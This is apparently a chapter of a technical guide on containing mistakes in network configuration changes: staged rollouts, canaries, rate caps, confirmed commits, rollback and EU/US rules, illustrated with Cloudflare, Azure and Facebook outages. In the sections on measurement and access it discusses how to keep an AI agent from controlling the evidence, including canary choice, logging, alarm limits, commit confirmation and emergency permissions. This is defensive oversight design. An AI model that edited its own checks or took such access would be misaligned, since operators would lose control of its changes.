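Some harmful changes will pass every check. A staged rollout limits the damage by applying each change to a small part of the network first and extending it further only while measurements stay normal. Engineers call the devices or customers that receive the change first "canaries", because a fault should show there before it reaches anyone else.

A rollout program, separate from whoever wrote the change, can run the procedure:

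```
for each stage (canaries, then 10%, then 50%, then everything):
    apply the change to the stage
    wait
    compare the changed devices with unchanged ones
        healthy:                         go on to the next stage
        unclear:                         pause and call an engineer
        clearly worse, or data missing:  reverse the change everywhere
```

Cloudflare releases its software in stages. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, explains that its system continues, pauses or reverses a release according to measurements that engineers choose for each service. For example, a team might require that less than 0.1% of web requests over the past ten minutes ended in a "500" error, which means that a server failed. Cloudflare also replays measurements from past incidents to find out how quickly the system would have reacted. An operator could run the same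 test before relying on such a system to contain an AI agent's mistakes.

### Choosing the canaries

Suppose a large company tries a change on ten randomly chosen routers, and the change causes a fault on 2% of all its routers. Each canary has a 98% chance of avoiding the fault, so all ten avoid it 82% of the time (0.98^10). The canaries reveal the fault only 18% of the time. If a fault shows on a share p of devices, the chance that k random canaries reveal it is:

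```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Random canaries | Chance of revealing a fault on 2% of devices |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |

For a 95% chance, the company needs roughly 3/p canaries, or about 3,000 if the fault affects one device in a thousand.

Choosing canaries at random is inefficient because faults tend to follow a router's model, software version or role, such as serving a branch or joining data centres. If the company has twelve combinations of model and role, and a fault affects every device in one of them, one canary from each combination is certain to reveal it. Twelve random canaries would reveal it only 22% of the time.

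If the fault also depends on, say, a setting that half the devices in that group have, a single canary from the group has a 50% chance of revealing it, and three have an 88% chance. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 affected only customers served by the older version of its proxy, so canaries that all used the newer version would not have revealed the fault. When Google released its new quota check, no region yet had a rule that could trigger the crash, so the share p was zero and no number of canaries would have helped.

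Operators also like to start with their least important devices or customers, and these may not be typical of the rest. A branch office with three employees may never use the service that a change breaks. Later stages therefore need their own waiting periods and comparisons, because they may be the first to include the devices or traffic that expose a fault.

### Measuring what customers experience

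If the wrong "deny" in R2's list were part of a change to 40 branches, a program that checked only device status would find R2 healthy and send the change to the other 39. The program also needs to open test connections from the head office to a computer at the changed branch, and compare the branch's real traffic volume with that of unchanged branches.

Error rates can also miss failures, because a server can't count requests that never reach it. When Cloudflare withdrew customers' prefixes in February 2026, much of the traffic for those addresses no longer reached its network. Tuber and Trumic write that Cloudflare is working on ways to monitor directly whether customers' services behave correctly.

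A device may also count as healthy too early. On 30 September 2026, ordinary automation was updating pairs of gateways that connect companies' own networks to Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), gateways restarted and counted as healthy before they had recovered their configurations and routes. The automation then updated the second gateway in the pair, and some customers lost their connections because neither gateway had its routes. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways loaded their last working configurations from local storage.

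The opposite error occurred a day earlier in a Microsoft service that supports AI models in Sweden. Its health check required a connection to a database. When an overload blocked new connections, the check failed and automation restarted instances of the service, which left fewer to handle the load. The service recovered after engineers removed the database connection from the check.

Comparisons should measure the canaries separately from the rest of the network. If canaries carry 1% of the network's traffic and 5% of their requests fail, the error rate for the whole network rises by only 0.05 percentage points, which is below a 0.1% limit, but the canaries' own error rate is 50 times that limit. Canaries also need to handle enough traffic to reveal a fault. If a fault makes one request in 200 fail, a canary that handles 200 requests during the wait has about a 37% chance of recording no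 failures.

An AI agent should not control any of this evidence. If the agent chooses the canaries, it may pick devices similar to the ones it designed the change for. If it can edit logging settings or alarm limits, a mistaken repair could disable the log or alarm that would have revealed the mistake. The rollout program should choose the canaries, run test connections from equipment the agent cannot reach, and treat missing measurements as a failure. The agent must also not change the canaries during the wait, since another edit would make the comparison meaningless.

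### Waiting long enough

Many small stages give little protection if the fault develops slowly. Suppose a change goes to 1%, 10% and then 100% of a network at ten-minute intervals, and causes a fault that takes 20 minutes to appear:

| Minutes since the start | Share of the network with the change | Share with a visible fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 1% |
| 30 | 100% | 10% |
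| 40 | 100% | 100% |

The canaries start to fail just as the change reaches the whole network, so the operator has to reverse it everywhere within 20 minutes to spare most customers. If the first wait were 25 minutes, the fault would appear while only 1% of the network had the change, but a healthy rollout would take 35 minutes instead of 20.

Averaging the error rate adds to the delay before an automatic stop. With a ten-minute average and a limit of 0.1%, a fault that makes 0.2% of requests fail takes about five minutes to reach the limit if there were no errors before.

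Microsoft had a failure of this kind on 29 October 2025 in Azure Front Door, a service with more than 210 sites worldwide that receive traffic for customers' websites. Customers' configuration changes passed through several stages, usually in only five to ten minutes overall, and each stage had to stay within limits on errors and delays. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how a sequence of these changes, handled by two versions of Microsoft's software, produced incompatible data. Servers loaded the data normally but crashed later, when a background task cleaned up old data.

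By then the change had passed every stage, and the rollout system had saved it as the "last known good" configuration, the copy meant for automatic rollback. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025). In an early review quoted there, Microsoft blamed a defect that let the change bypass safety checks. But Tiwari and colleagues, in a later and more detailed account, write that the checks ran and passed. Neither account mentions an AI agent.

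Microsoft responded by making the servers finish all processing before they report success, so faults of this type should show within ten seconds. It also added stages and lengthened the waits, raising the total rollout time to about 45 minutes. But a customer who blocks an attacker now waits longer for the rule to take effect everywhere.

Microsoft then gave every server a separate process that carries no customer traffic and loads each new configuration first. In a second article, also called *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that by March the rollout time had fallen to about 20 minutes, and that Microsoft planned to reduce it to 15. In a drill in January 2026, engineers deliberately submitted a faulty configuration. The new process crashed, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic was not affected. However, this safeguard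 would not stop a wrong "deny", because it loads normally.

### Cloudflare's Code Orange programme

Before its outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare released new software gradually, first to employees' traffic, then to free customers and then to growing shares of everyone else. But it sent most settings through a separate system, Quicksilver, which reached 90% of servers within seconds.

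On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme that took priority over all its other engineering work. The company planned to release configuration changes as carefully as software, make its systems behave better when one component failed, and give engineers faster access in emergencies. It aimed to finish by the end of March 2026, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, reports that the work is complete.

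The main new tool, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it in stages, monitors the network's health and reverses the change automatically if a stage fails. Teams decide what goes into a package. It can be a data file, like the list of features that crashed the proxy in November, or a single control, like the kill switch that engineers used in December. Before Snapstone, releasing settings gradually took considerable work from each team, and many did not do it.

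Under the process that Snapstone extends to settings, each team chooses the measures of success and failure, the stages and waiting times, and the response to a failure. Some teams tolerate very few errors and accept that this will sometimes stop a good change.

Cloudflare also began splitting its services into independent copies for different groups of customers. It has done this with Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers. One copy serves only free customers and receives each change first, while the copies for the most important traffic receive changes more slowly. A faulty change should therefore affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it, but free customers bear more of the risk.

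If a server cannot read new data, it should now keep using the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no such copy, it either passes traffic with reduced functions or blocks it, depending on what engineers chose in advance for that service. In a repeat of the November outage, the proxy would reject the oversized file and keep using the old one. If the old one were missing, traffic would pass without the usual bot detection.

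This works only when software can recognise the data as bad. A file of the right size with the wrong features would still load. Old data can also become harmful, for example if a router keeps sending traffic towards a link that no longer exists.

Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both outages, and that a repeat of the November error would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Both claims are predictions about failures its engineers already understood. The completion report gives no count of bad changes Snapstone has caught, good changes it has stopped, or incidents before and after its introduction. Cloudflare also says its own changes no longer spread instantly "in most cases", which leaves some exceptions. In August 2026, Cloudflare's public list of post-mortems contained no outage after the programme ended, but it also omitted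 the February outage, so the list is weak evidence that the work succeeded.

While the programme was under way, an automated policy change in January 2026 made a router in Miami announce BGP routes it should not have. In February, the clean-up task began deleting customers' prefixes. Tuber and Trumic write that engineers were still working on staged testing for the address database when the task went live. Operators who plan to replace manual work with an AI agent could avoid this by finishing the safeguards before turning it on.

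### Circuit breakers and caps

A staged rollout tests one change at a time, so an agent could still do great damage through hundreds of small changes that each look harmless. A circuit breaker automatically stops changes when they come too fast or affect too much of the network.

After the February outage, Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker for its address database. The live network would receive snapshots of the database instead of following it directly. The circuit breaker would stop new snapshots if prefixes were disappearing too quickly or too widely, and could also do so if customers' services showed signs of failing. During a stop, customers would temporarily be unable to change their settings, but their traffic would keep flowing under the last good snapshot.

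The simplest form is a cap on how many devices or routes an agent may change per hour. A low cap limits the damage but stops more legitimate work. Suppose an AI agent edits six devices in an average hour, and the need for each edit arises independently of the others. The number of edits then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a normal hour exceeds a cap of c is:

```
1 − (sum of e^(−6) · 6^n / n!  for n = 0 to c)
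```

| Cap per hour | Chance that a normal hour exceeds it | False stops in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3% | 31 |
| 12 | 0.9% | 6 |
| 15 | 0.05% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | almost none |

If an engineer needs half an hour to investigate each stop, the investigations take more than 15 hours a month with a cap of 10 devices and about 11 minutes a month with a cap of 15. The higher cap lets a faulty agent change only five more devices before it stops, so it seems like the better choice.

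Real faults are not independent, though. The failure of one shared site might require 30 edits within an hour, and every cap in the table would stop the agent during the emergency. An operator could let an engineer raise the cap on a named group of devices for a limited time.

A false stop can also delay people whose work doesn't involve the agent. Cloudflare writes that whenever a failure halts Salt, the software that configures its servers, all other configuration deployments wait until a person finds the cause.

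The cap has to cover the effects of a change as well as the number of commands, because one command can withdraw thousands of routes. It also has to apply to all the agents on a network together, or five agents, each with a cap of 15 devices an hour, could change 75 devices in an hour. If the count resets at the top of each hour, a single agent could change 15 devices at 10:59 and another 15 at 11:01. Counting over the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

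An hourly cap will not stop an agent that repeats a mistake slowly. An agent that disconnects one branch an hour stays far below every cap in the table but disconnects 24 in a day. A second cap could limit how many changes the agent makes before an engineer examines a sample of them.

Lifting a stop can itself cause problems. Before Microsoft's gateways failed in September 2026, a temporary restriction had been holding back their updates. When it expired, many updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways overloaded the system that supplied their configurations. Microsoft is now changing the process so that paused updates resume in stages. Repairs that an AI agent has queued during a stop would also need to run in stages, and the agent should first check whether each one is still necessary.

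### Urgent, global, delayed and overlapping changes

Security fixes are the usual reason for skipping stages, since attackers may exploit a flaw while the operator waits. But even a short stage can catch faults that appear quickly. Cloudflare's December 2025 change set off alerts within three minutes, so a five-minute trial on a small share of customers, including some on the older proxy, would probably have revealed the fault.

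Microsoft accepts a longer delay for routine security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses. Azure Front Door receives new data daily, but each update takes more than 12 hours to pass through the rollout stages. A new threat may therefore get through for half a day, but a faulty list is much less likely to block legitimate traffic worldwide.

Exceptions for maintenance are risky too. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before Azure Front Door's larger outage, engineers bypassed its protection system while manually cleaning up incompatible data that the system had correctly blocked. The data spread and crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft now sends clean-up work through the same stages as any other change.

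Other changes affect many routers at once, so an operator can't test them on one router first. When a router announces a new cost for an OSPF link, every router in that part of the network recomputes its paths. When a network withdraws a prefix from BGP, the withdrawal spreads across the internet. An operator can sometimes still divide such a change, by withdrawing one prefix before a thousand or by raising a link's cost in small steps. For shared databases, the operator can separate the record from the settings in use, as Cloudflare planned to do with its snapshots. If a change can't be divided, the operator depends much more on the checks made before it.

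Any reasonable wait during a rollout can miss faults that appear days later, especially if the rollout never includes the conditions that trigger them. One defence is to update part of the network later than the rest. Microsoft moved some of its own critical services to a separate set of Azure Front Door servers that run a day-old configuration. Those servers should keep working if a fault appears within 24 hours, but they also receive improvements a day late. Operators should also keep several older configurations, because the newest one believed to be good may already contain the fault. Microsoft's engineers can now return to any earlier configuration.

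Finally, several changes are often under way at once. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers in one week, about one every three hours and 20 minutes. If each took ten hours to spread, about three would be in progress at any time. When measurements worsen, the rollout program has to identify which change to reverse.

An AI system rolling out two changes, A and B, can compare four groups of devices: those with neither change, only A, only B, or both. If errors appear only in the group with both, the combination is at fault. But five changes would need 32 groups, each too small to reveal much. It is more practical to delay any change that affects the same devices or traffic as one already in progress.

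The combination may also include a change that finished long before. In Microsoft's gateway incident, an earlier change had made each configuration request take longer to process, which did little harm until the paused updates resumed. Engineers took more than three hours after the first alert to identify that change. Because reversing a change can also cause faults, they reversed it in one region and checked the result before continuing with the others.

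## Rolling back, and what cannot be rolled back

Staged rollouts and circuit breakers limit how far a bad change spreads, but the operator still has to reverse it wherever it has taken effect. A router can load its old settings in seconds. The change is harder to reverse if it has cut off access to the router, if other changes have followed it, or if customers and other networks have reacted to it.

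### A change that undoes itself

Suppose an AI agent at the head office tightens the security settings on a branch office's router and accidentally blocks its own management traffic. The agent cannot send a correction, because the router would drop that too. Unless the company has another way to reach the router, someone has to travel to the branch.

A confirmed commit avoids the trip. It is a change that a device undoes by itself unless it receives confirmation within a set time. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, sets out the procedure for NETCONF, a standard way for programs to configure network equipment:

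1. The agent edits a "candidate" copy of R3's configuration, which has no effect on traffic.
2. The agent commits the copy with the "confirmed" option. R3 applies the new settings and starts a timer, which runs for 10 minutes by default.
3. The agent or another program tests the network.
4. If the tests pass, the agent sends a second commit and R3 keeps the new settings. If they fail, the agent can cancel the change, and R3 returns to the old settings immediately.
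5. If R3 receives neither message before the timer runs out, it returns to the old settings by itself.

R3 also reverts if it restarts during the wait, or if the session that sent the change ends. In this example, the agent would regain access within ten minutes without anyone touching R3.

The protection depends on how well the agent tests the change before confirming it. Suppose the agent wrongly changes line 10 of R2's list to "deny" and confirms as soon as R2 accepts the edit. The error cuts off the branch but not the agent, so the confirmation reaches R2 and R2 keeps the error. The network equipment maker Juniper has a management program that uses confirmed commits by default. Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* suggests that the program confirms each change immediately, which would show only that the router still responds.

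An agent can also confirm a change by accident. On Juniper routers, the command "commit check" normally tests a configuration for syntax errors. But according to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, it also confirms a change that is waiting for confirmation. An agent that ran a syntax check during the wait would make the change permanent.

The operator can take this decision away from the agent. A program that sends a confirmed commit can attach a token, and the device then accepts confirmation only from a session that presents it. If a separate rollout program sends the change and keeps the token to itself, the agent cannot confirm too early. However, the token also keeps the change in place if the session ends, so a locked-out operator may have to wait for the timer to run out before the device rolls the change back.

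The timer has to suit the change. Schmid and colleagues found that routers can take more than three minutes to recover from a very large change, so a test within a two-minute timer could fail even though the change was sound. A ten-minute timer would miss a fault that takes 20 minutes to appear.

Each device runs its own timer, so a change to several routers can be only partly reversed. In the earlier example, the company moved its internet exit from R1 to R3. If R1 and R2 keep their new routes but R3 reverts, R2 and R3 pass internet traffic back and forth in a loop. The rollout program should test all three routers before it confirms the change on any of them, and then check that each one received its confirmation.

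### Three ways back

Once a change is permanent, an operator can restore a saved configuration, reverse the faulty edit, or leave the edit in place and correct the fault with a new change. The choice matters most when someone has since made a legitimate change.

Suppose R2's list is correct at 9:00. At 9:05 an AI agent wrongly changes line 10 from "permit" to "deny". At 9:20 a security engineer adds line 5, which stops guests at the head office from reaching the branch's payment terminals. At 9:30 the branch reports that it has lost its connection.

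| Way back | Branch's connection | Guests' access to the terminals |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the 9:00 configuration | Works | Open, because line 5 is gone |
| Change line 10 back to "permit" | Works | Blocked |
| Add a line 7 that permits traffic from the head office | Works for the head office only | Blocked |

Restoring the 9:00 file ends the complaint but exposes the payment terminals.

The numbering of saved configurations can make this worse. Juniper routers keep up to 49 of them and number them backward from the latest commit. If R2 were a Juniper router, number 1 at 9:30 would be the configuration from just before 9:20. Loading it would remove the good change, line 5, and keep the wrong "deny". Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, observed the same mistake with Git, a program that stores versions of files. After a colleague had saved a later version, a command to go back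 one version undid the colleague's version and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

Confirmed commits carry a similar risk. By default, several people can edit a Juniper router's candidate configuration at once, and a commit by any of them activates everyone's edits. An automatic reversal then removes them all. Enns recommends locking the configuration before editing it.

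Waghmare and Sufi also tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had changed the file. Restoring the original erased the later work in all eight tests. A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged.

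*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a similar pattern for changes to the software that runs an AI agent. Success required keeping the later change, so restoring everything necessarily failed in all 300 tasks. Restoring only the values that the first change had altered worked in all 300 tasks when the two changes affected different parts, but in only 159 when they affected the same part.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more likely it is that a later change overlaps with the faulty one. Suppose an operator makes 2,000 changes a month at random times, spread evenly over 500 routers. The chance that a router with a faulty change has since received another is about 0.6% after an hour and about 12% after a day.

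An inverse edit can also remove more or less than it should. If an agent creates an access list and an engineer later adds a rule to it, deleting the list deletes the engineer's rule too. An inverse edit can leave settings missing, as ByteDance's engineer found after switching BGP neighbours off and on again. A program that receives no reply may send an inverse edit twice. Setting a link's cost to 20 twice is harmless, but lowering it by 10 twice gives the wrong cost. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires each edit's inverse to be registered before the edit runs. Ordinary software can then apply the inverse without calling the language model.

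Sometimes only a new fix will work. The old configuration may refer to equipment that someone has since replaced, or it may contain the fault too, as Azure Front Door's "last known good" configuration did in October 2025. But a new fix takes longer to prepare, and nobody has tried it.

### What the old configuration does not bring back

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a system exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must have permission to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A saved configuration can meet the first two. Changes that affect live traffic usually fail the third, because customers' programs and other networks react within seconds. After the operator restores the old file, several effects can remain:

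- Broken connections stay broken until a person or program opens new ones.
- Other networks have to learn withdrawn routes again. When Cloudflare withdrew customers' prefixes in February 2026, users' connections wandered between networks in search of a route until they timed out, which Tuber and Trumic call "BGP path hunting".
- DNS servers elsewhere keep copies of old answers for a set period. If that period is an hour, some users may go to a wrong address for up to an hour after the repair.
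- Deleted records need a backup. Recovering them is why Cloudflare's repairs took so much longer than stopping the faulty task.
- Disconnected customers all try to return. If a million phones reconnect within ten seconds, the network receives 100,000 requests a second. Spread over ten minutes, the rate would be about 1,700.

Some of the harm remains even after the network is repaired. If guests could reach the payment terminals for 20 minutes, someone may have copied card data. AT&T could not go back and connect the emergency calls that had failed during its 2024 outage.

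An operator could let an agent act alone only when the action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible", and suggest that agents act without asking only in the two safest. But people may disagree about which class an action belongs in. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with help from an AI system, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the rest as harder to reverse than in the draft. Testing the reversal on a copy of the network gives better evidence that it will work than the action's class does.

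### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

In 2021, one command disconnected Facebook's data centres and also disabled most of the tools its engineers needed to reconnect them.

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private backbone of fibre-optic cables. Smaller facilities connect the backbone to the internet and answer DNS queries. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity instead took down all its connections. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug let it through.

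The DNS servers at the smaller facilities still worked, but Facebook had set them to withdraw their BGP routes whenever they lost contact with the data centres. This makes sense when one facility has a fault, because users' queries can go to another. This time every facility lost contact at once and withdrew its routes, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, saw errors before DNS failed and for some time after it returned, which suggests that restoring the DNS routes alone would not have ended the outage.

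Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network. Their out-of-band access, which should not depend on the network under repair, was down too. The loss of DNS had also broken many of their internal tools for investigating faults. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Once they were inside, protections against tampering made the routers hard to modify.

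Reconnecting the backbone was also dangerous. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded anything from electrical systems to caches, which store frequently used data. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Its engineers had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, but they raised the load gradually and avoided further large failures.

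The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Its effects spread beyond Facebook. Bill Woodcock of the Packet Clearing House told Krebs on Security (2021) that stray DNS traffic rose by 40% worldwide.

Facebook's account does not identify who or what issued the command and does not mention an AI agent. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, the company declined to add anything. Outsiders therefore cannot tell why the tool failed or whether narrower permissions would have prevented the outage.

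### Keeping a way in

Out-of-band access helps only if it shares nothing essential with the main network. If a company connects a mobile-data modem to R3's maintenance port, engineers still can't log in through it when R3 checks passwords with a head-office server that it can no longer reach. Facebook has not explained why its out-of-band network failed. Rogers' engineers also lost management access during the Canadian outage of 2022.

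Cloudflare found a similar dependency in its login system. It protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage of its network could lock out the engineers trying to repair it. Its break-glass access, meaning emergency permission to bypass normal controls, covered only a few people and a limited set of tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorise engineers on 18 key services. More than 200 staff used them in a drill on 7 April.

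Wider emergency access makes misuse easier. Facebook's engineers thought that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. An operator can reduce the risk by making emergency permissions expire after a few hours and alerting other staff whenever someone uses them. An AI agent should not hold these permissions, because a mistaken diagnosis could then lead it to bypass every approval and check.

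Drills also reveal dependencies that nobody has written down. An account published by the engineering conference @Scale (2023) describes how Meta, Facebook's parent company, tests the recovery of a whole region. Meta first restarts the system that controls the region, then the services, and lets users' traffic return only once caches and copied data are ready. It also tracks dependencies continuously and tries to keep the control system independent of what it controls.

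### When the agent loses the network

An AI agent may run on one network, use a language model on another company's servers and receive telemetry over the links it is repairing. Its own mistake could cut any of these connections:

| What the agent cannot reach | What happens | What can still reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| The router it changed | The agent cannot send the inverse edit | The router's confirmed-commit timer |
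| Its language model | The agent stops, perhaps halfway through a change | A program on site with a stored rollback plan |
| Its telemetry | The agent cannot tell whether the change worked | A rollout program that treats missing data as a failure |
| All three | The agent can do nothing | The router's timer, or an engineer with out-of-band access |

Operators lose control of an agent when its connection drops, even briefly. In a test reported in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026), a mobile device running an agent took 35.7 seconds to switch from Wi-Fi to a backup connection. During that time, the device could not send logs or receive commands, so an order to stop would not have reached the agent. This was one device in one test, and other networks may recover much faster or slower.

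A model on the company's own server would keep working without the internet, but a small model might repair much less, as happened in the tests by Asadli and colleagues.

Operators can also arrange for people to take over, as long as the call for help can reach them over a network that is still working. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of AI agents at a large cloud provider that calls in human operators if an agent does not respond in time.

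When the agent reconnects, its history may include an edit that the router has since reversed, and the agent could build its next repair on that edit. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the agent a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. It also reverses changes to remote services. Restoring only local files could leave the agent's records inconsistent with what those services still contain.

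### Who should trigger a rollback

Few designs for AI agents include any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over time, found it in 27 of 435 works, and undoing effects on the outside world was even rarer.

One option is to let the agent reverse its own mistakes. Asadli and colleagues instructed their network agent to undo any edit that caused regressions and try something else. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured how much undo helped agents that repair cloud software. STRATUS scores the system's condition before and after each attempted repair:

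```
severity = w1 × alerts
         + w2 × broken service targets
         + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each problem counts. If severity has not risen, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, ordinary software reverses the agent's commands in the correct order. STRATUS blocks commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

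With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 problems when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It solved 3 when it retried without undoing them, and 2 when it had only one attempt. The sample is small, but the results suggest that failed repairs leave faults that make the next attempt harder.

Attempted repairs can harm a live network even if they are later undone. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, a bad repair doubles the severity from 15 to 30 before the system reverses it, and customers would have worse service in the meantime. The severity score also misses faults that telemetry doesn't detect. For example, if an agent restored the branch's connection by deleting R2's whole access list, severity would fall and STRATUS would keep the change.

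A separate program can apply stricter tests than the agent would choose for itself. In Malik's system, one AI agent makes the change and another checks it and triggers the rollback. Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human help and that every rollback finished in time, but does not say how many rollbacks there were. Two agents may miss the same faults, so a conventional program with fixed limits is safer for the most important tests.

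People reverse changes more slowly than software, but they can judge whether a reversal would reopen a security flaw or erase a colleague's work. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that writes a reversal script for every action it proposes, which an analyst can run with one click. The script becomes unsafe once someone else changes the same settings, so it should check for later edits before it runs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that easy reversal may also give users less reason to monitor their agents.

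The best trigger therefore depends on how much time has passed. While a change awaits confirmation, the router's timer and the rollout program can reverse it without human approval. After that, a program can safely apply the inverse edit if nobody has changed the related settings and the result passes the usual checks. If someone has changed them, an engineer should decide which edits to keep.

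## Rules and standards for automated changes

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. The law requires some of them, depending mainly on what service the operator provides and much less on whether a person, a script or an AI agent made the change. An AI agent that repairs routers will probably fall outside the strictest part of the European Union's AI law, but rules on cybersecurity and outages may still cover its changes.

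### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems, including AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services, data centres and public telecoms networks.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly, as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure to prevent injury or property damage. AI that controls the fire alarm in a cloud data centre qualifies, but AI that manages trouble tickets, predicts network load or optimises a network does not. AI used solely for cybersecurity is also excluded, which probably includes an agent that only blocks attackers at a firewall. Even a safety component counts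 as high-risk only if an EU country has named the operator as a critical entity under a separate law.

On this reading, an agent that corrects line 10 of R2's list is not high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes this less certain. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A repair agent's purpose is efficiency, but a bad edit could block emergency calls, as a person's unreviewed change did at AT&T in 2024. The Commission drafted its guidelines before the amendment and has not yet finalised them.

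The European Commission writes that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is high-risk, so an operator cannot avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having an engineer approve every change. A supplier cannot avoid them by splitting the work among several agents, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

If an agent is high-risk, the Act requires its supplier to design it so that people can understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The operator must assign this oversight to trained people with the authority to act. They don't have to approve each change, so an agent could still make unreviewed changes. The supplier must also warn overseers about the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which is a real problem when people approve nearly every request they see. The system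 must record events automatically, and the operator must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as radio equipment. A system already in use before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppliers may replace an agent's language model with a newer one several times a year, and it is unclear whether this would count as a significant change.

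The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and that the others were still in development.

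### Change management under NIS2

A different EU law already regulates configuration changes directly. A 2024 regulation sets out what NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires of providers of cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks, DNS and managed IT services, among others. The regulation does not list telecoms network operators, whose duties under NIS2 come from national law. A phone company that also sells cloud services would be covered for that part of its business.

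Covered companies must follow change management procedures for every release, modification and configuration change, including emergency ones. They must document each change and, to the extent their own risk assessment requires, test it and assess its likely impact beforehand. If an emergency prevents them from following the normal procedures, they must record the result of the change and explain why they could not follow the procedures.

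These rules make no exception for changes made by AI. They do not require a person to approve each change, so an agent could comply by submitting its edits to an automatic check and a staged rollout. An agent that edits a live router first and tests afterwards would be harder to justify. Calling every repair an emergency would not help the company much, since it would have to write an explanation each time.

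Another clause lets a service provider connect to the company's network only after an authorisation request and for a set period, such as the length of a maintenance job. This could be a problem for an agent that a supplier runs from its own cloud and keeps connected all day to wait for alarms. The company could instead run the agent itself or open a new, limited session for each repair.

The regulation also defines which incidents are serious enough to report. For a cloud or content delivery service, these include:

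- a complete outage of more than 30 minutes;
- reduced availability for more than an hour that affects over 5% of the service's EU users, or over a million of them, whichever is smaller;
- a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

NIS2 requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of discovery, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

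The time limits favour companies that reverse their mistakes quickly. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 lasted 25 minutes, so it would not have met either of the first two tests, but the financial loss could still have made it reportable. If an agent made the same mistake twice within six months and each cost a large company €300,000, the two would count as one significant incident, because they share a cause and their combined cost exceeds €500,000. An operator therefore needs records that show when separate faults came from the same agent error.

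### Outage reports and penalties in the United States and Britain

American rules focus on the outage itself. Under the FCC rules in force during AT&T's 2024 outage, a phone company had to notify the agency within two hours of discovering an outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected at least 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that left 30,000 customers without service for 30 minutes would reach that total. The company had to file an initial report within three days and a final report within 30 days.

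The FCC has also penalised companies for poor change control. In 2024 Verizon agreed to pay $1.05 million over an outage in December 2022 that blocked emergency calls in six states. A faulty security policy file had caused an outage two months earlier, but nobody had removed it from the list of available files, so an employee was able to apply it again. AT&T paid $950,000 in the same year over a 2023 outage that began when a contractor's technician disabled part of its emergency-call network during a test. The test had not gone through the usual technical review because it was not part of planned maintenance.

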